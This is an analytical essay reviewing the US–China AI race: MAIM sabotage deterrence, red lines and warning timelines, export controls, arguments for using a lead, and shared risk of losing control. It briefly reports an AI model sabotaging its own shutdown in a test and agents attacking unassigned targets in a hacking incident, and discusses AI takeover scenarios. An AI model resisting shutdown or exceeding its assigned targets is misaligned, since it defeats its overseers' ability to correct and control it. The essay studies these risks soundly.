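Spies can count chips and watch data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter just as much. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with far less infrastructure than American developers were using. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them. Spies would have to watch many sites, with at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it,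 so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

These weaknesses could lead to two opposite mistakes. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. Arnold fears that each government, knowing the other might strike on poor evidence, would want to strike first. Errors in estimating the AI lead therefore do more harm under MAIM than in ordinary competition, because they can start a conflict.

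Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. Governments will fear a rival's breakthrough whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM, and it at least gives them ways to talk and to inspect. That is partly fair, but a frightened government without a policy of sabotage may do nothing, if only because it has no plan and attacking civilian data centres is still far outside normal behaviour. Officials would find it harder to hold back if they had prepared the attack and told the other side to expect it.

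Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, places the greatest danger in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. If she is right, sabotage that slows both countries without stopping either would also add to the danger by making that period longer.

### Where to draw the line

AI development has no red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a single event that both sides would recognise. Wildeford and Delaney point to "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps each too small to justify an attack. Mazarr, restating the RAND objections, says there is no obvious threshold at which a government could justify starting a war. He and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

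Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursive self-improvement as the red line, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation without people. This is a better line than "AGI", which they agree is too vague, because it names an activity that rivals have particular reason to fear. But companies reach it gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. As companies move from researchers who use agents to agents that need no researchers, a rival would have to decide when the line had been crossed, probably without being able to see inside the company.

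Other possible triggers are no easier to define. In a Lawfare interview, host Kevin Frazier suggested that superhuman ability in cyberattack or in creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks replied that "it would depend."

He and Khoja think some vagueness is harmless and may even help. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly which attacks would qualify, but the American power grid has never been taken down by one. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks, or through small attacks if talks fail.

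The example shows that a vague threat can deter, but a blackout is sudden, and its victims know at once that something has happened. When the process is gradual, the leading country can always believe that it can go a little further. In *Against racing to AGI*, written before their work with Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that MAIM also depends on both governments already believing in it. They compare this to the danger in nuclear crises that somebody fails to get the word. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will not take a threat over it seriously, and may find out too late that the other side meant it.

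Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, because a government might then accept the risk of nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat would therefore be most believable when the least time remained to carry it out.

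### A timeline of warning and response

The rival's warning time runs from when the leader crosses the red line until the leader's AI is strong enough to defeat sabotage or make it pointless. In that time, the rival has to detect the crossing, decide to act, and carry out a successful attack. If these steps take longer than the warning time, the threat of sabotage is not credible.

The figures below are illustrative and in weeks. They assume that the rival normally needs eight weeks to detect the activity, four to decide and four to act.

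| Situation | Warning | Detect | Decide | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement takes a year | 52 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 weeks to spare |
| Self-improvement takes three months | 13 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 weeks too late |
| It takes six months, but the leader has hardened its projects | 26 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 2 weeks too late |
| It takes three months, but the red line comes six months earlier | 39 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 23 weeks to spare |

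The speed of self-improvement is in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it producing superintelligence in months to years, which they regard as plenty of time. By their account, Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a fast takeoff in minutes, hours or days, which would leave no human government time to respond. Even months may not be enough, because a rival that needs sixteen weeks to decide on an attack would be too late to stop a three-month process. Sixteen weeks would be quick for a decision to attack a nuclear power.

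The escalation ladder makes this worse. Suppose an American self-improvement effort takes six months, and China detects it and begins with a limited attack in week 16. China waits four weeks for an answer, spends four more deciding on a stronger attack, and needs another four to carry it out. The second attack comes in week 28, two weeks after the Americans have succeeded. Escalating in steps gives the leader time to back down, but the leader can use that time to finish. A rival that understood this would be tempted to skip the milder steps or act on weaker evidence, and either would remove much of what makes MAIM safer than a surprise attack.

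An earlier red line helps more than anything else in the table. Abecassis proposes drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centres, both of which are easier to see than what a company's models are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that transparency could support earlier lines with wider margins. But an earlier line also forbids more. A rule against very large data centres, many of which American companies have already built, would stop harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones.

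### Whether the laggard keeps the power to disrupt

MAIM can replace parity only if the weaker country can still sabotage the stronger one's projects when it needs to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that it could. They expected governments to protect major AI projects better as the stakes rose, and thought the projects might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix security flaws. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. If every covert method failed, only missiles would remain, and a state might fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous model inside.

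This worry became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed that a frontier developer can search for weaknesses with a tool its rivals lack and repair its own systems before those rivals have an equivalent.

China has sometimes been able to use American AI tools, as Anthropic says happened in the 2025 spying campaign. This becomes harder when American companies keep their strongest models from general release. The more hacking depends on frontier AI, the more China's ability to disrupt American projects depends on what those companies decide to share.

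This does not mean that defenders are winning. A model that finds software flaws quickly helps attackers at least as much as defenders until the flaws are repaired, and an attacker may need only one. Repairing software also doesn't protect against a disloyal employee or an attack on a power line. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations, published in August 2026, of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Containing an AI is a different problem from keeping out Chinese hackers, but it would be surprising if companies that cannot reliably contain their own models could already keep out a determined state.

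China can probably still interfere with American AI, but its threat to do so may weaken if the American lead grows. The cheap, deniable methods at the bottom of the escalation ladder depend on flaws that better AI can fix, while physical attack depends much less on who has the better model. A wider gap would therefore leave China with the most dangerous options, and Washington might not believe China would use them because doing so could bring nuclear retaliation.

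A better model would make it easier for the United States to disrupt Chinese projects. American chip controls already slow Chinese AI without an attack, and China cannot restrict American supplies of AI models to the same degree. The threat of sabotage would restrain both countries only if the leader did not use its advantage to hold the other back.

Dispersing AI facilities would also make sabotage harder. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that an attacker would not need to, because frontier training takes place in a few enormous centres. That answer is reasonable while training remains concentrated, but MAIM gives the leading country a reason to disperse it. Delaney notes that moving development into hardened or scattered sites would be slow and expensive, and that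 China might catch up in the meantime.

The RAND critics would encourage such protection. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no country could gain total dominance at a single moment. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each hides, disperses and defends its own systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favor making the American AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

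Combining their approach with MAIM would be dangerous. If Washington moved its AI underground to survive an attack, a Chinese government that had adopted MAIM would see the United States preparing to pull far ahead, and might conclude that it had to strike before the work was complete. Which policy is safer depends mainly on whether Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. If he is, China will have time to respond to each American advance and does not need the ability to sabotage American AI. If he is wrong, resilience would protect a country that is about to become dominant.

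### What agreement could rest on sabotage

The simplest agreement would forbid both countries from letting AI develop its successors without human direction. Each would open its largest projects to some inspection and keep the means to disable the other's projects if the other broke the rule. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could provide one.

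Such a rule would meet one of the main Chinese objections to limits on AI, because it would limit how far AI could advance rather than how fast. It would also avoid a dispute like the one over the Soviet veto, which helped sink the Baruch Plan, because each country would enforce the agreement itself rather than trust an international authority. But each government would then have to judge whether the other had cheated, and would face all the detection problems that Arnold describes.

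Getting inspectors in would also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand transparency. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs transparency to see. He thinks the state would have to threaten something else, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja believe governments could start with ordinary espionage and add inspections as they came to prefer being watched to being attacked by mistake. Washington and Moscow made a similar move from spying to agreed satellite monitoring, but it took many years, and missiles were much easier to count.

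Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues have since proposed a more restrictive agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available. This would give up some benefits of new AI in return for a limit that countries would cross long before they reached superintelligence.

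Any agreement based on MAIM would also be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotaging data centres does not stop people from improving algorithms and chips. Eventually a country could pass the old frontier without a large data centre, leaving its rival no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute this, but they hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can move to a system based more on verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see value in that time for safety research and negotiation, but they worry that countries would spend it training AIs to defeat rivals, and that such AIs might be more inclined to seek power. They remain unsure whether deterrence is worth its risks.

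If MAIM held the United States at a red line for several years, China would probably use that time to catch up. Delaney describes the hoped-for result as the two countries increasing their capabilities slowly and together. The threat of sabotage would then be a way to reach parity, and would substitute for it only until China caught up.

An American government might anticipate this and refuse. Wildeford and Delaney write that it could instead promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, protect its projects, and make it hard for China to tell how far those projects have advanced. They call this strategy risky, but it would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, and they are not sure that it is more dangerous than MAIM without agreed red lines.

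## The case for widening or using a lead before it closes

A government that expects to win has little reason to let its rival catch up. Several writers want the United States to keep or widen its lead in AI, and nearly all of them want tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Although they largely agree on that policy, they make four separate arguments, some of which conflict.

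| Argument | What the lead is for | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the gap, then bargain | Making Beijing accept limits and keep to them | Yes, later and mostly on American terms |
| Secure the lead while it can be secured | Setting the rules for AI and deterring aggression | Welcome, but not the main purpose |
| Spend the lead on safety | Buying time to make AI controllable | Needed by the time the lead runs out |
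| Refuse AI arms control | Military superiority | No |

### Widen the gap, then bargain

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, and before that worked on arms control with Russia. He thinks a useful agreement is out of reach while China believes it can catch up and does not fear what Washington would do if it cheated. In his article for CFR, he gives three ways to change this:

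- Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that China then keeps its promises.
- It could tighten the controls until the gap is much wider, a policy McGuire calls "maximum pressure".
- It could change nothing and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

McGuire favours maximum pressure because letting China catch up would rely on Chinese goodwill, and waiting for a crisis would rely on a disaster happening. He puts the present gap at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four. He says AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, leads of eight, eighteen and twenty-four months are capability gaps of 4, about 23 and 64 times. These multiples help explain why he expects Beijing to change its mind, though they don't measure military power.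 If China were that far behind and frightened of American AI, it might care more about limiting the United States than about keeping its own AI development unrestricted.

McGuire argues that a much weaker China could be held to such a bargain, even though it would have the most reason to resent the terms, because American AI would be good enough to catch violations and help punish them. He thinks any agreement made today would be impossible to verify, and that a large lead would supply some of the verification that satellites provided in 1972. This is plausible for violations that leave traces on a network, but Beijing would have trouble telling a search for cheating from a search for military secrets.

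McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Their views give some support to the remark Beall heard in Beijing. McGuire takes them as proof that goodwill will not persuade China to negotiate. The same views also count against his own plan, because a treaty that China signed while two years behind would look much like what the strategists describe.

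His best historical evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, after earlier nuclear talks had produced nothing. The United States was far ahead at the time, so a frightened country that is behind can make agreements quickly. But the crisis also led Moscow to close the gap. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told John McCloy, Kennedy's negotiator, that the Americans would never be able to do this to Moscow again. China could likewise sign a modest agreement under pressure and then spend the next ten years catching up so that it never had to sign another.

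The plan has a weakness on the American side as well. McGuire admits that China would have little leverage, and he wants to keep export controls out of the talks, although Chinese negotiators most want to discuss them. Washington could then offer only a limit on its own AI, when it had the least need to accept one. A later administration could easily keep the lead and not make the agreement. McGuire can reply that the United States would still want China's help in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. The two countries do share that interest, but it calls for rules about who gets access to models and does little to justify limits on frontier development.

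### Secure the lead while it can be secured

Anthropic makes a more urgent argument, which does not depend on a later bargain. Its *2028* (May 2026) says that Chinese laboratories have enough talent to compete but too few chips, and that they stay close to the frontier in two ways. They smuggle American chips or use them in data centres abroad. They also use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks Washington might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both routes now.

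Recursive self-improvement makes the case urgent, because controls imposed after the country with more chips had begun to pull away would come too late to make much difference. Anthropic therefore expects to look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity". The company had already made a similar argument in Senate testimony in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the biggest controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Feith (2026) told senators the following June that the United States faced a "historic opportunity" to preserve its advantage.

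Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and still gaining, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies reach in 2028. Other countries build their economies on American AI, and the lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap and adequate AI across the developing world, and gains a large say in the rules. Anthropic recommends three steps to reach the first outcome:

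- Tighten controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- Make clear in law that large-scale distillation is illegal, and help American companies share what they know about it.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries adopt it before Chinese companies can win them over.

The strongest argument for a lead is safety. Companies in a close race are under pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to slow them down. A long lead should ease both problems. Anthropic also says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, but it offers much less support for this claim. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. That is a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but it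 does not show that a weaker China would negotiate.

A lead over China would not end the race among American companies, either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI and Google are that close behind, Anthropic will feel most of the pressure it describes even if China is two years behind. Only regulation or an agreement among the companies would relieve that pressure.

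Critics often object that pressure teaches China to do without American technology. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the export controls, and that these programmes have not closed the gap. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The programmes' early start shows that the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, though they may well have strengthened it. Chinese executives have said that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Wang Qi of Tencent said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption "in the short term".

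Wang's qualification is important. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Chinese companies are hard to hold back. Both sides could be right, since controls might keep China well behind in 2028 but still leave it needing nothing from American suppliers by the late 2030s. In that case, Washington could get the most Chinese restraint in exchange for access to chips in the next few years, when supporters of this argument least want to make that trade.

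### Spend the lead on safety

A lead can also give a country time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays widely read in Washington. He expected AI to begin automating AI research within a few years. A country two months ahead, he argued, would have to rush through that dangerous stage, while a country two years ahead could give up part of its lead to get safety right. He wanted the United States to build computing power quickly and protect its laboratories from Chinese spies. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

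Nobody at the frontier of AI development was proposing to slow down until September 2026, when Amodei did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents involved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

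Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend.

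Amodei also set a limit on how far the United States could slow down alone. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. By his own figures, that lead is too small. In November he wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using up the whole lead would allow a delay of at most a year, the shorter end of his "year or two", and China would draw level just as AI was becoming most dangerous.

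This explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with stricter export controls. If controls slow China by six months, the United States can slow by six months more without losing ground. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would almost exactly cover an extra year or two. But controls take time to work, and they antagonise the Chinese government, whose cooperation Amodei eventually wants. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, described the plan accurately when he complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Amodei would presumably reply that he cannot count on Chinese cooperation and needs a fallback.

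In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argued that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and backed three bills to restrain China. A week later Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. He therefore seems to object mainly to the United States stopping alone.

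Anthropic had by then delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

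Rules about how companies use their new models would do more. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next ones, and Amodei wants a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates of the delay are medians from wide ranges, and assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress:

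| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead. But if Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories stay close by distilling American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy and might slow them too. The United States could then slow down by more than its lead without falling behind. Amodei's rule, as Bauschard reports it, leaves out this point in his favour.

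Lifland's deeper objection is that a year or two is not enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. It would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. Only if China seemed determined to race regardless would it have the United States resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, the lead is too short to make AI safe by itself and is mainly useful for giving Washington some time to negotiate. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can settle yet.

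Amodei also has a financial interest in this argument. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in Stan's report that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The export controls Amodei wants would hold those competitors back. These interests make it harder for him to persuade Beijing that safety is the real aim, though they don't make his argument wrong.

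### Refuse AI arms control altogether

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose an agreement with China now or later. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They think this would help China catch up, since it would speed up while everyone else slowed down. They add that inspectors cannot count AI as a weapon, because the same model can write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack without any change in a country's inventory.

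They would rather deny China everything it needs for frontier AI, including chips, cloud access, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that the main American and allied chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years, and think good policy could achieve ten. They also want the United States to go as fast as possible to keep its technical superiority and "escalation dominance", an advantage at every level of a conflict, so that the other side never gains by escalating.

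Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. A better example for them would be the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then broke on an enormous scale. That treaty resembles an AI treaty more closely than the missile agreements do, because it had no inspections and covered a technology with many peaceful uses. The Soviet record on the missile agreements, which were easier to monitor, was mixed but better. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the limits on missile defence, but American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

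Dodge and Hochberg's case depends on verification. A speed limit that both countries kept would preserve the American lead, so China would gain only if it cheated without getting caught. They say verification is nearly impossible, but their own policy requires the United States to know where advanced chips are, including those already sold. A government that could enforce such controls could also count many of the chips a treaty would cover. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that smugglers and cloud customers get around the controls today, which weakens both their policy and a treaty.

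Dodge and Hochberg also say little about how the contest would end. If the chokepoints lose half their strength within a decade, the United States must gain something durable from going as fast as possible before then, or China will end up with comparable AI and no agreement. They could answer that a decade of superiority is valuable even if it ends, and that a bad treaty would end it sooner. They also worry that AI systems may be developing "a mind of their own", citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow one. This worry fits less well with their advice, because it would normally be a reason for a country to be careful about going as fast as possible.

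### Windows of opportunity

Talk of a breakaway year or a historic opportunity fits a familiar and dangerous pattern in international politics. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera used "window of opportunity" for a fading chance to attack and "window of vulnerability" for a growing weakness. A state that is losing ground often sees both at once, because it can win today but may not be able to defend itself later. Van Evera argued that such a state is more likely to start a war and tends to rush its diplomacy, issuing demands and deadlines when it might otherwise have kept talking.

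If China is catching up, the United States is tempted to act before its lead closes, and China is in danger until it does. If the United States is pulling away, the positions reverse. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead from eight months to twenty-four would thus shift much of the temptation to act early from Washington to Beijing. Bauschard makes this objection to Amodei, writing that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". The Cairo Review's essay uses the example of Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made. If Beijing thought those companies were close to AGI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

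In the summer of 1941, Washington cut off Japan's oil, hoping to restrain it. Japan had enough in reserve for perhaps two years, and its leaders decided to fight while their fleet could still sail. Chip controls are milder, because they slow the growth of an industry rather than threaten to immobilise an existing navy. China also has nuclear weapons, which make an invasion less likely and give it less reason to panic. Still, McGuire and Anthropic both say publicly that the AI lead will shape the military balance, so Chinese officials could see the controls as a military threat.

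Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, and it might once it exists. But the danger is greatest while the gap is widening, because China could see what was coming and still have some chance of preventing it. A sudden breakthrough would give China less time to react than a slow, public campaign to widen the lead, but it would also leave less time for the bargain McGuire has in mind.

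### The preventive-war debate of 1945 to 1954

The United States once had a much clearer lead in atomic weapons than it now has in AI, and some people wanted to use it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unreliable foreign power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

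The debate over attacking the Soviet Union continued after the first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly in August 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. As late as 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs.

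No president took this advice. At first the United States lacked the means, with about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. A military committee concluded in May 1949 that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill some 2.7 million people without making Moscow surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe, so America's allies would have suffered the consequences. NSC 68, the review of strategy that officials gave Truman in April 1950, made both military points and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman said in a broadcast that September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

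Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than his public remarks suggested. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an endless arms race might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. About a year later his government adopted a policy rejecting it. By then Soviet bombers could do serious damage to the United States, but Eisenhower also objected to what would follow even an easy victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what anyone would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and millions of starving people.

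The lead was useful in less violent ways. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American policy was cautious in 1950 and 1951, when officials felt unprepared for war, and became more assertive by 1953, after an enormous military buildup. This gives McGuire's case some support, since it suggests that a larger lead affects how countries bargain. But the lead did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up, and Washington got no limits on Soviet weapons in exchange for it.

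Some of the restraints of that period might be weaker with AI. Officials rejected a preventive war partly because it would have killed millions and exposed Europe to invasion. A country with far better AI might hope to disable a rival's data centres, or even its weapons, without killing many people, and a president could find such an attack easier to approve. China's nuclear forces are the main reason to doubt it would be safe. Eisenhower's question about the day after would remain, because even a defeated China would have more than a billion people, a huge industrial economy and the knowledge to rebuild its AI.

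### What the lead would be used to do

Supporters of a larger lead rarely propose attacking anyone, but they are often vague about what they do propose. The Cairo Review's essay criticizes Washington for talking about a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, without explaining what it would be used for. Bauschard asks which lead is supposed to matter, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or engineers.

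The sources contain some definite uses for a lead. An American company that reaches a new capability first can repair its country's software before a rival can attack it. Anthropic says that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead could also help the United States check that China was keeping an agreement, as McGuire hopes, or give researchers time to work on safety, as Amodei hopes. China might be able to tolerate all of these uses. It would have much more to fear if the United States used its lead to break into Chinese networks at will, disable Chinese weapons or dictate the terms of trade.

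The two groups of uses would look the same to Beijing at first, because both begin with tighter controls and faster American progress. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations but also wants democracies to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and it does not say what those terms would be. Dodge and Hochberg want escalation dominance, which is close to what China fears. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared Mythos to a machine gun in an opponent's hands while China was still sharpening swords.

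Washington could reduce this fear by saying what it would not do with a larger lead. It might promise, for example, not to use AI to disable China's nuclear forces or to overthrow the Communist Party. Aschenbrenner came closest to proposing this in 2024, when he suggested guaranteeing that the United States would not interfere in China's affairs, but he would have made the offer only after it was clear that America had won.

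## The case that shared exposure to uncontrollable AI makes parity unnecessary

A lead in AI helps a country only if it can control the systems it builds. Developers lose control when AI systems act against their intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. If a country lost control of an AI that could defeat any army, it would be in as much danger as its rivals, however far ahead it had been. Some writers conclude that the United States and China already share something like the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War, and could agree to stop short of superintelligence without first reaching parity.

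### Why being ahead would not protect the leader

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what follows if supporters of a race are right that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They do not defend either belief.

For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent and improve so fast that rivals could neither keep up nor step in. But AI is also hardest to control when it improves that fast. Methods that work on one model may fail on a model many times more capable, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse because it draws people and money away from safety. And an AI able to overwhelm every other military could presumably overwhelm its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control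 is, but they argue that anyone who expects the advantage to be enormous should expect the danger to be large as well.

This is a good reply to someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects sudden dominance. It is much weaker against people who want a lead for ordinary reasons, such as stronger industry or better cyber defences. They can expect gradual progress, doubt that AI will bring either sudden dominance or loss of control, and keep competing. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so a government persuaded by their argument might still keep its export controls.

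Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer a common defence of racing, that safety researchers need better models to study and to help with their work. They agree that better models help, but argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and so learn less at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails one.

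### When restraint is worth more than racing

Suppose, for illustration, that each country values winning the race at 1, its rival winning at 0.2, and loss of control at 0. Let q be the chance that the race ends in loss of control, and w a country's chance of winning if it does not. The expected value of racing is then (1 − q)(w + 0.2(1 − w)).

Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the laggard has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that an agreement to hold back is worth 0.7 to the leader and 0.3 to the laggard, because the leader would keep some of its advantage.

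| Chance of loss of control (q) | Racing, leader | Racing, laggard | What both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.36 | Racing |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.32 | Racing |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.29 | Restraint |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.25 | Restraint |

Both countries change their choice when q passes about 17 percent. Published estimates of related risks fall on both sides of that threshold. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 percent. In a survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. These are not estimates of q, because they cover other disasters and are not conditional on a race, but they suggest that two well-informed governments could place q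 on different sides of the threshold.

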